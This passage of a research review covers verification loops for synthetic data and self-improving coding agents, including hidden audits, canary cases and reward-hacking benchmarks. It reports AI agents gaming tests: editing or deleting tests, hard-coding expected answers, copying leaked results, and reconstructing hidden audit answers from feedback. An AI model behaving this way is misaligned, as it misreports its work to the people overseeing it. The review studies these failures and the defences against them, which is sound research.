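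Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, drop the specially arranged inputs that Yi and colleagues use in their proofs. Sheen and Zhou's verifier has access to the right answer and accepts any output whose error is below a set limit. A tighter limit isn't always better, because it leaves fewer examples to learn from. If retraining updates only some of the model's coefficients, the final error can fall and then rise as the limit tightens. Moderate randomness in the outputs helps, because otherwise the verifier mostly accepts outputs that the model already fits well. Repeatedly retraining the whole model under a sufficiently tight limit shrinks the contribution of the initial error geometrically, as in the simpler model.

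### Digit images, news summaries and hidden rules

Yi and colleagues also tried the loop on models that do not satisfy their assumptions. They trained an image generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round it kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit, and the generator retrained on those. The researchers scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. With the strongest verifier, the best score after 40 rounds was 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images degraded severely. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined.

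The strongest verifier had learned from 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator, so the loop passed some of that information to the generator. When the generator started with all 60,000, filtering no longer improved its score, although it still prevented collapse.

A second measure, the generator's loss on real test images, showed the predicted reversal. The loss, which is lower when the generator accounts for those images better, fell for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then rose. After 50 rounds it was about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Meanwhile the pictures kept getting sharper, which is what the verifier selected for, so sharpness alone would not have revealed the decline.

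For text, Yi and colleagues used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and a collection of news articles with reference summaries. They first trained the model on an eighth of the collection. Then, in each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the verifier kept the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the references. The model's score on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, whereas without filtering it fluctuated around its starting value. The experiment supports the prediction of early gains, but it gives little evidence of where a biased verifier would lead a language model, because this verifier had the reference summaries.

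Zenil and colleagues compared a closed loop with two loops that received true answers. They chose 48 hidden rules from a set of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A learner saw the first eight digits of a sequence, then went through 14 cycles of adding a digit to its evidence and choosing a rule that fitted. In the closed loop, the learner's current rule supplied each new digit. In the other two, an outside source supplied the true digit, at a random position in one and at the position where the leading candidate rules disagreed most in the other.

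| Source of new digits | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Exact rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True digits at random positions | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True digits where candidates disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

In all three loops, the learner's rule always agreed perfectly with its accumulated evidence, so agreement couldn't distinguish the loop that learned nothing from the two that succeeded. The size of the gap is less surprising, because eight binary digits can separate at most 256 cases, far fewer than 11,250, and the two successful learners received 14 more true digits. Their outside source was also never wrong, so the comparison tests the effect of having a verifier but not how well an imperfect one would work.

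### How accurate a verifier has to be

Selection can help only if the model sometimes produces something better than its usual output. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of test problems. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that close for 60.4% of problems. But the candidate it rated most probable was within 1% for only 19.2%, so the network's own ratings didn't reliably identify the good answers.

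Feng and colleagues then asked how good an outside selector needs to be. Suppose a generator labels cases yes or no and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The verifier accepts correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the accepted cases matches the best possible classifier if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above that value. The condition amounts to requiring that more than half of the accepted labels be right. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones puts the threshold at 0.75, so even a generator that is wrong 70% of the time would do.

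The requirement can be weaker still if the model generates new answers in each round. Suppose each new version gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the accepted answers it was trained on. The verifier just described then triples the ratio of right to wrong answers in every round. A model that starts at 10% right goes to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%, even though it started below the threshold for a single round. It can improve because it keeps producing both right and wrong answers for the verifier to choose from, whereas a classifier gives only the majority answer.

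Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards each answer according to how it compares with the model's other answers to the same problem. Let J be the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The share p of wrong answers to a problem then changes at a rate proportional to

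−J · p²(1 − p)² / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a noisier verifier only makes this slower. If J is negative, they take over. If the model never gets the problem right, p is 1 and nothing changes. Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a three-billion-parameter language model as it learned to write Python programs, and its accuracy on unseen problems rose or fell according to the sign of J.

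This seems to contradict Yi and colleagues, whose loop never recovers from the verifier's errors. The difference is whether the errors are random or systematic, which also decided the outcome when Wilson and colleagues flipped training labels. A biased verifier favours the same wrong answers every time. If a verifier is right on 95% of problems but reliably favours a wrong answer on the other 5%, J is high on average but negative for that 5%, and training will teach the model those wrong answers.

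An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to a verifier's quality. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with noisy rewards. Its average score stayed within about one percentage point of the noise-free result at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. They warn that their data are also compatible with larger losses and do not establish a general tolerance. A stronger model is also not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues trained on news summaries written by the language model Llama-2, and got worse results when the more capable Llama-3 selected the summaries than when Llama-2 selected its own.

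### Verifiers that remove diversity

In the worked example, the model learns only an average, and its outputs always have the same spread. Most generative models learn the spread too. If a filter is more likely to accept outputs near its centre, the outputs it accepts have a narrower spread than those it received. The next version of the model learns that narrower spread, and the filter narrows it again.

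Qiao and colleagues prove that filtering with a verifier can undo the protection of keeping old data. If the verifier accepts a fixed fraction of the outputs in each round, always those nearest its target, the variance falls to zero even when developers keep every earlier data point, including the real ones. Without the filter, the same growing pool would preserve nearly all of the variance. The loss follows a power law, fast at first and then slower.

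Qiao and colleagues are concerned with organisations such as hospitals, which cannot pool their records and so have to verify synthetic data against their own patients. A valid case that is rare in one hospital can look like an error there. To test this, they split a collection of small photographs very unevenly among ten parties and retrained an image generator for ten rounds, keeping a quarter of the generated images each time. Random selection gave a final FID of 106 (lower is better). Two filters that compared images with the uneven local collections did worse, at 116 and 115, and a third did slightly better, at 102. When the parties instead computed a shared reference without exchanging any photographs, the score was 85 or 71, depending on the method. The local filters reduced the decline when each party's collection was representative. They also beat random selection on photographs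 of faces, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to faces having much the same structure.

A verifier that scores some outputs higher than others has a similar effect, even if its knowledge has no gaps. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider a selector that chooses from a large pool of outputs and is more likely to pick those with a higher reward r. Each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and then rescales the total to one. Over many rounds, even a small difference in reward drives the probability of the lower-reward output towards zero. If one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by about 10% per round, and by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 rounds.

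Falahati and colleagues show that alternating between two rewards can prevent this. If the selector uses the first reward with probability q and the second otherwise, and each reward gives low scores to the outputs the other scores highest, the model ends up dividing its outputs between the two high-scoring groups in roughly the proportions q and 1 − q. The result assumes that outputs outside both groups become less likely in every round, so they still disappear, and the model loses the variety of the original data.

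A retrained model can lose variety in its solutions even if the verifier accepts every correct answer. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, if a problem has several correct solutions, the one the model used most often at the start eventually replaces the others.

### From small models to large ones

Yi and colleagues are cautious about how far their theorem extends. It assumes one true set of coefficients, so a model's distance from that set measures how good the model is. A language model has many qualities that can conflict, and for open-ended writing there may be no single true model to approach. The results of Feng and colleagues and of Rad and colleagues require only that outputs can be judged right or wrong, so they fit mathematics and programming better than essays.

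The proofs also hold constant several things that change in a large system. They assume that each new version of the model fits the accepted data exactly or almost exactly, and that the verifier's error rates stay the same as the model changes. Those rates may change if the model learns to exploit the weaknesses of a learned judge, or if the correct answers change while the verifier stays frozen.

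The evidence supports the general pattern better than the specific numbers. Filtering produced early gains in the linear simulations, the digit images and the news summaries, and the digit experiment also showed the later reversal. But these models are very small by current standards, and the programming experiments, which used models with three to eight billion parameters, tested noisy rewards, not long-run convergence to a biased verifier. The turning point came at round five in the worked example and at rounds 10 to 15 for the digits. It depends on the verifier's bias, its strictness and the quality of the starting model, and nobody can calculate the bias without knowing the truth. Developers of a large model would have to look for the turning point by testing successive versions on real data that the verifier did not help choose.

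## Experiments with agents that write their own tests

An agent that keeps rewriting a program often has to maintain its tests too, because nobody can write a new specification after every edit. The agent then controls both the program and the evidence that it works. Guo and colleagues studied this arrangement with Atari video games, where they could measure how well each program played without showing the agent the result.

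### High self-scores, poor play

Each run started from a weak game-playing program and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the program, the tests and the latest results, then submitted new versions of both the program and the tests. Its self-score, usually the share of its own tests that passed, could range from 0 to 1. The final program then played 30 hidden games, and its average score was the measure of true performance. The hidden games behaved slightly differently from the ones the agent could observe. For example, the console might repeat the previous move instead of carrying out the new one.

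Seven models each worked on five games. All 35 final programs had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs had perfect self-scores in all five games. Yet its Seaquest program scored zero, compared with about 68 for random play, and its Pong program lost every point.

The count of 15 needs care because six of those programs lost Pong by the maximum 21 points, and random play does hardly better, losing by 20.7 on average. The other nine are clearer failures, since five of them scored zero. The rules were also altered, so even a careful tester might have overestimated how a program would cope with unseen conditions. The experiment therefore shows that a high self-score is poor evidence of performance under changed conditions. It is less informative about how well the agents judged the games they could observe.

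Some agents never found a good program and wrote tests that their poor one could pass, while others found a good program and then made it worse with later edits. In one Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, true performance reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while nearly all the agent's tests passed throughout. Neither failure requires deliberate cheating, because an agent can lose track of its true performance by testing the cases that its latest edit was meant to handle.

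### How much a self-written test can tell a gate

Guo and colleagues' lower limit on an acceptance gate's errors, α + β ≥ 1 − TV, has a short proof. Any gate that decides from evidence the agent can see will reject on some set of that evidence. If the new version is no worse than the old one, the evidence falls in this set with probability α, the rate of false rejections. If the new version is worse, it does so with probability 1 − β, where β is the rate of false acceptances. By definition, these two probabilities differ by at most TV, so (1 − β) − α ≤ TV, which rearranges to the limit.

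The formula doesn't give the size of TV for real agents, but a large experiment on ordinary software allows an estimate for one simple gate. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in successive stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code. The agents could write and run tests but never saw the hidden ones. The work passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour 52.7% of the time when the agent's last test had passed, and 45.2% of the time when it had failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the figures were 68.6% and 68.1%.

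These totals imply that the agent's last test passed in about 77% of correct stages and 70% of incorrect ones. A gate relying on that result alone would reject 23% of the correct stages and accept 70% of the incorrect ones. The two error rates add up to 0.93, compared with 1 for a coin toss. A gate that also used the agent's code and logs might do better, since the limit depends on all the evidence available to the gate.

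Agents also ignored useful evidence. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. It had run the same test on the starting code to check this in only 23 of those cases.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) directly measures how often model-written tests fail a correct program and how often they pass a wrong one. Four models wrote test suites from a specification, and the experimenters ran the suites on a correct program written by people and on wrong programs for the same request. Depending on the model that wrote the suites, the correct program passed only 30% to 56% of the time, and the wrong programs failed 13% to 84% of the time. The two error rates add up to 1.31 for Fable 5 and 0.74 for GLM-5.2, where a coin toss would give 1. The wrong programs came from only 7 to 20 software projects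 per model, so these sums are very rough.

Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines agents that wrote checkers for other programs and then tested those checkers. Some checkers contained a restriction that the task did not justify, such as accepting repairs only in certain files. In eight of the 16 cases, every correct solution the agent used as a test happened to satisfy the restriction, so the tests could not expose it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that calculated how a structure moves under load and allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed.

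An agent that writes its own tests can still produce good programs. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, gave a strong model precise specifications for three small services, and its programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. They then ran the model's own tests against 46 planted faults. These tests caught 85% of the faults on average, while tests from a fresh session of the same model that had not built the programs caught 95%. The missed faults typically affected behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. A self-improving agent can break such behaviour in a later edit without failing a test.

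Evidence from outside can reduce false acceptances while increasing false rejections. Even after Sion and April corrected a defect in the software that ran the outside tests, those tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs, whereas the builder's tests blocked none.

Self-written tests can still be useful under this limit. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not prove their remedy is the smallest or the only one that would work. The limit also applies to outside evidence, which helps only if it separates versions that will do better in real use from those that will do worse.

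### A gate that the agent cannot see into

The remedy is SEAL, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop ("exogenous" means that the evidence comes from outside the agent). It leaves the agent free to write tests and use them for debugging, but takes away their power to decide which version survives. In each round,

1. the agent submits a new program together with its new tests, and the system checks that the submission is valid;
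2. the agent's tests produce a self-score, which the system records but does not use;
3. the system runs the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden audit cases, which are separate from the agent's tests and from the games that measure true performance;
4. the system accepts the new version if its audit score is no more than a small allowance below the current version's score;
5. otherwise it restores the previous program and the previous tests together;
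6. the agent learns only whether the system accepted or rejected its submission.

If b is the current version's audit score and c the new version's, the rule for acceptance is

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|),

where δ_min is a fixed minimum allowance and ρ is a proportion of the current score. The audit is an ordinary scoring program, with no human or language model acting as judge. Restoring the tests along with the program prevents a rejected edit from leaving weaker tests behind. Returning a single accept-or-reject bit limits how much the agent can learn about the audit cases, as the theory of reuse predicts.

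The rule blocks clear losses but does not require gains. Since each comparison is with the current version, small losses can add up. If ρ were 5%, ten accepted losses in a row could cut the audit score by 40%. SEAL also reuses its audit cases in every round, so it lacks the kind of guarantee that Lu's fresh paired evaluation provides.

### Most of the gain comes from being able to go back

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with several alternatives on Breakout. Two of the alternatives regulated the agent's tests without adding outside evidence. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. Both left four of the six models with worse programs than they had with no protection. An agent can make its tests stricter on cases that hardly matter, and its new program can beat a trivial one while losing most of what the current program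 can do.

A third alternative kept SEAL's rollback but triggered it based on the agent's own tests. A fourth was identical to SEAL except that the agent also saw the audit scores. The table gives true performance in points, averaged over three runs, and the ± value is half the difference between the best and worst runs. For comparison, random play scores 1.7 and a human player scores 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Rollback decided by the agent's tests | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
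|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

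SEAL has a higher average than no protection for all six models. Each entry comes from only three runs and the ranges are wide, so the agreement between models is better evidence than any single row. SEAL may also have gained from extra attempts, because the experimenters did not give every condition the same number of proposals.

They therefore ran a smaller comparison on four of the models, with equal numbers of proposals. The final programs averaged 7.7 points without protection, 13.9 with rollback decided by the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Rollback based on the agent's tests thus produced about four-fifths of SEAL's improvement, and for DeepSeek it scored slightly higher than SEAL, 16.4 against 16.2. All three methods found similarly good programs during their runs, but without protection the final program was on average 6.9 points below the best in the run, compared with 0.5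 and 0.4 points for the two methods with rollback.

Agents lost most of their performance by overwriting good programs, and even a gate that relied on unreliable tests prevented much of that loss. Hidden evidence had an advantage of only 1.5 points over the agent's own evidence in the matched runs, which is too little to be sure of from so few models. The experiment did not include a gate that rejected the same number of edits at random, which would help to show how much of the benefit comes from the tests and how much from changing the program less often.

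SEAL also did well in three other games. In 12 comparisons against running with no protection, it scored higher in nine, tied in two and scored lower in one. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without SEAL because the agent never found a good program for the gate to preserve.

### What happens when the agent sees the audit scores

Revealing the audit scores made the biggest difference to Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, whose average fell from 35.1 to 12.7. This drop is weaker evidence of an effect than the averages suggest, because the scores with and without the reveal meet or overlap. The three runs with sealed scores spanned 52 points, so with an average of 35.1 the worst of them cannot have scored much above 18. The best of the three runs with revealed scores must have reached about 18.

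The pattern across models is slightly stronger evidence that hiding the audit scores helps. Revealing them lowered the average for five models and left it unchanged for the sixth. If disclosure made no difference and the models' results were independent, five changes would all point the same way about one time in 16. The average over the six models was 9.1 points without an audit, 15.4 with the audit scores revealed and 21.5 with them hidden, so the revealed audit still provided about half the benefit of the hidden one.

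More detailed feedback can make an audit useless. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes an agent that received its exact error on every case, treated the errors as equations, and reconstructed the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions.

Disclosing a test can also make a system appear to have improved if nobody runs a separate evaluation. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment on automatic prompt improvement, in which a program revises the instructions given to a language model. Accuracy was 95.3% when the program received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. The higher figure mainly reflects the program's adaptation to the test. In the Atari experiment, by contrast, the agents' true performance was measured on games outside the audit, so adapting to the audit could not raise it directly.

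### When the audit picks the wrong version

A sealed audit can still be wrong. In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek, SEAL accepted two early versions and then rejected all 19 later ones. The second accepted version raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The agent had not seen or tampered with the audit. The audit had ranked the two versions in the wrong order, which can happen with any limited set of cases.

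The later rejections were probably right, because those candidates scored only 5.7 to 8.0 on the audit. But the rejections also kept the agent at 13.8, since SEAL compares each candidate with the current version and does not return to older ones. An operator could keep earlier versions and retest them on new cases. But without the separate measure of true performance, the operator would have seen only a rising audit score and had no reason to retest them.

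### A working pipeline with cases that nobody can pass

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running a self-improving system on real work, mostly reviewing contracts and legal documents. The system, PROCTOR, rewrites other agents' prompts. One language model diagnoses the failures, another drafts a change, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of the three can run tests or apply a change. A coordinating agent does both, and its mechanical checks override the Teacher's opinion. One check, for instance, rejects any change that tells an agent to read files. After applying a change, the coordinator reruns the training cases and undoes the change if fewer pass.

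PROCTOR's coordinator sets aside some cases at the start as a frozen holdout, which the models that propose and review changes never see. After each round, the coordinator reads only the overall pass rate on these cases and raises a warning if the training score has gone up but the holdout score has not. Even an overall score can leak information through repeated use, so *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests adding an untouched final set.

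Most of the holdouts contain only four to eight cases, so one case can move the score by 12 to 25 percentage points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases, including all seven of Wahi's compliance suites, have no holdout. The largest holdout has 19 cases, and in one round of improvement its pass rate rose by 10.5 points while the training pass rate rose by 11.1. Wahi regards this as real evidence that the gain generalises. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because 10.5 points is only two cases and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case.

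The unpassable cases were accidental. One, in a suite of 47 contract cases, had an official answer that called an ordinary full stop a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract produces that answer, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47 because the agents had found saved results in their working folder and copied the expected answers. With the files removed and no tools available, the same agent passed 68.1% of the cases. Across six suites, every run with access to saved answers scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

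Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries. A perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result. Canaries can detect a leak even when no one knows how it happened, but they would miss an agent that copied most of the answers without copying the canary's, or that failed the canary on purpose.

Over roughly 50 rounds, the automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of the 13 had passed the mechanical checks and received the Teacher's approval, but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher could judge the text of a change but couldn't tell how well it would work. Two other rejections happened partly because the drafting model's instructions allowed more examples per change than the mechanical check did.

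The drafting model may still learn to satisfy the Teacher without improving the prompt, because it can try again up to three times after a rejection and retains the objections. The mechanical checks recognise only the wordings on their list, and three of the eleven kinds of failure that Wahi describes have no mechanical remedy. In one case, a data-processing error produced an official answer that marked a contract without required tax clauses as acceptable, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to match it. A holdout drawn from the same records could contain the same error, in which case the deletion would pass.

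This is a field report based on single runs with one family of models, and it has no control group without the safeguards. It establishes that these failures happen in real use and that particular checks caught particular changes, but it can't show how much the safeguards improved PROCTOR's prompts.

### Testing gains on evaluations that the agents had not optimised

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at the AI company Anthropic that used several layers of outside evidence. AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and obeying instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model, and saw their scores on three to five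 benchmarks, but never saw the test questions.

The searches reused small test sets adaptively. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each, and a typical search scored roughly 150 methods. Even if the agents had fixed all 150 methods in advance, the worst-case formula would guarantee only that each score was within about 15 percentage points of its true value, with a 5% risk of error.

Chen and colleagues therefore withheld one more benchmark for each behaviour from the agents, in files that only a separate evaluation program could read. The leading method beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. Some held-out benchmarks were more similar than others to the ones the agents were optimising for. The one for prompt injection used a new kind of task in which the model operated tools, while the one for power-seeking consisted of new games from a collection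 that the agents were already optimising for.

The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a separate final test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise advises protecting the evidence for a final report separately. They used Petri, which had played no part in choosing the methods. In Petri, one language model invents new situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the selected methods did better than untrained models on almost every behaviour and length of conversation, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

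An experiment with fewer benchmarks shows why the extra layers were necessary. A method's score is the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closes. One team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and scored 70.9% on it. The same method scored −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that the team had never seen, so it made the model worse on one of them. In a repeat with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), three teams each improved on their own benchmark but made almost no difference, on average, on the ones they had not optimised for.

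Higher benchmark scores also stopped improving Petri ratings much. For deception, where lower ratings are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The later benchmark gains may have come from overfitting, or the small models may have been close to the best behaviour they could learn. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two behaviours and do not decide between the two explanations.

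They also searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One such attempt reached the top three of a ranking, but none became a reported result. Language models did both the search and the confirmation, so the true number could be higher.

The Petri results have a similar weakness, since the auditor and judge were Claude models, like the agents that devised the methods. Petri was also independent only in the experiments that did not optimise for it. In a later experiment, an agent spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri as the target throughout its search. Its best result scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%.

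## Experiments with tests that an agent can read or edit

Tests written by somebody else can also lose their independence if the agent has too much access to them. An agent may be able to edit the tests, only read them, or not see them at all. Researchers call passing tests without doing the task "reward hacking". Making the tests read-only and hiding them each prevent some forms of reward hacking, but not all.

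| The agent's access | What the restriction stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Can read and edit the tests | Nothing | Weakening or deleting tests, and everything in the rows below |
| Can read but not edit them | Changes to the test files | Code that fits only the visible cases |
| Cannot see them | Code written to match particular known cases | Rough solutions that happen to pass, copying a leaked answer, learning the cases from repeated feedback, and interfering with the reported result |

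### Tasks that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests has solved the task as described. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering tests so that they contradict the task description. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by 3 and have equally many odd and even digits. Between 10 and 20 there are two, 12 and 18, but the altered test requires the answer 3, so a program can pass only by violating the description. In a "conflicting" version of each task, the tests require two different answers for the same input, so no function that answers consistently can pass.

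Zhong and colleagues had a language model alter the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered tests that the known correct fix or an empty fix could pass. They had no reference solutions for the contest problems, so some of those alterations may be faulty. They told the agents to follow the description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. An agent that passed therefore broke the instructions, whether it meant to cheat or misunderstood the task.

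On SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting versions, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of those with one wrong value.

The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 edited tests too, but they also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, changed how the program compared values, or made it return different results when called again.

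These differences determined how well each restriction worked. In the read-only condition, Zhong and colleagues restored the original tests before scoring. Agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as they had with full access, and Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing the tests, cheated much less. Agents could still cheat by using special cases and altered comparisons. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. A likely reason is that tests specify details that the description leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message, and a faulty hidden test can require something that nobody could have guessed.

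Two other measures reduced cheating with less harm to honest performance. On conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop if a test was wrong. The stricter wording did not significantly change its results on ordinary problems. Letting agents give up and ask for a human cut cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but reduced it much less for Opus 4.1.

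A newer model may leave the test files alone and still cheat. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models contest problems from *ImpossibleBench* with tests they could edit. On problems whose tests contained one wrong value, Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. Every time, the model passed by fitting its program to the wrong test, not by editing the test, so making the tests read-only would have prevented none of these passes. Ghosh also analysed 55 cheats, including some from runs with a warning about monitoring. Of these, 16 were in the first version of the program, before the agent had run any tests, so repeated failure did not cause them.

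### How much a hidden sample catches

Hidden tests can also be used to detect overfitting. If a program passes every visible test but fails a hidden one, the agent may have fitted the program to the cases it could see. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried this in *EvilGenie* on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which an agent could solve honestly. They withheld a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. The agents could read and edit everything else, including the script that ran the tests.

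Three commercial agents attempted every problem: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 clearly stated problems, Codex wrote answers to test cases directly into its program once, Claude Code did so three times, and Gemini never did. Gemini did modify the test script once. On the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or were wrong, the counts were four for Codex, three for Claude Code and two for Gemini.

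The hidden cases flagged 14 of the 462 submissions. On review, seven of these were reward hacks, three were rough solutions that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues confirmed 14 reward hacks in all, so the hidden cases caught half of them. Three of the other seven had also failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results did not single them out. The remaining four passed both sets of tests, and one of these was a correct program from the run in which Gemini had modified the script.

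Rough solutions were harder to catch. Claude Code produced 30 on the clearly stated problems, for example by searching small inputs properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Of these, 24 failed the visible tests, three failed only the hidden tests, and three passed both. Sample size is part of the reason. If a shortcut is wrong on 5% of inputs, ten random cases will miss the error 60% of the time, and it takes 59 cases to reduce that chance to 5%.

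GPT-5 did better as a judge that read the finished programs. On the Codex and Claude Code submissions, it missed two of 12 cases and wrongly flagged three others. Both misses and two of the false alarms were on ambiguous problems. The true number of misses could be higher, because people mainly reviewed submissions that some detector had flagged. Checking for edited test files mostly found cases in which Gemini had deleted the test script after its program had passed. Contest programs are short and easy to judge. In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

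Hidden tests are more informative when they differ in kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 large tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature alone, while the hidden tests combined features as a user would. All the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though individual tasks varied widely.

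The gap measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the program, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. The agent did cheat in some runs, including one in which it produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But features that work separately can also fail together because of an ordinary programming mistake.

### Shortcuts that appear during training

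Tests matter more when a model trains on their results, because training reinforces whatever passed. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) reviewed the commands that one of its models ran and the edits it made on software tasks used for training. An automated reviewer sorted questionable behaviour into seven classes. On average, 60.0% of all attempts passed their tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed |
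|---|---|---|
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing edits by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the software or settings that run the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Obtaining a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

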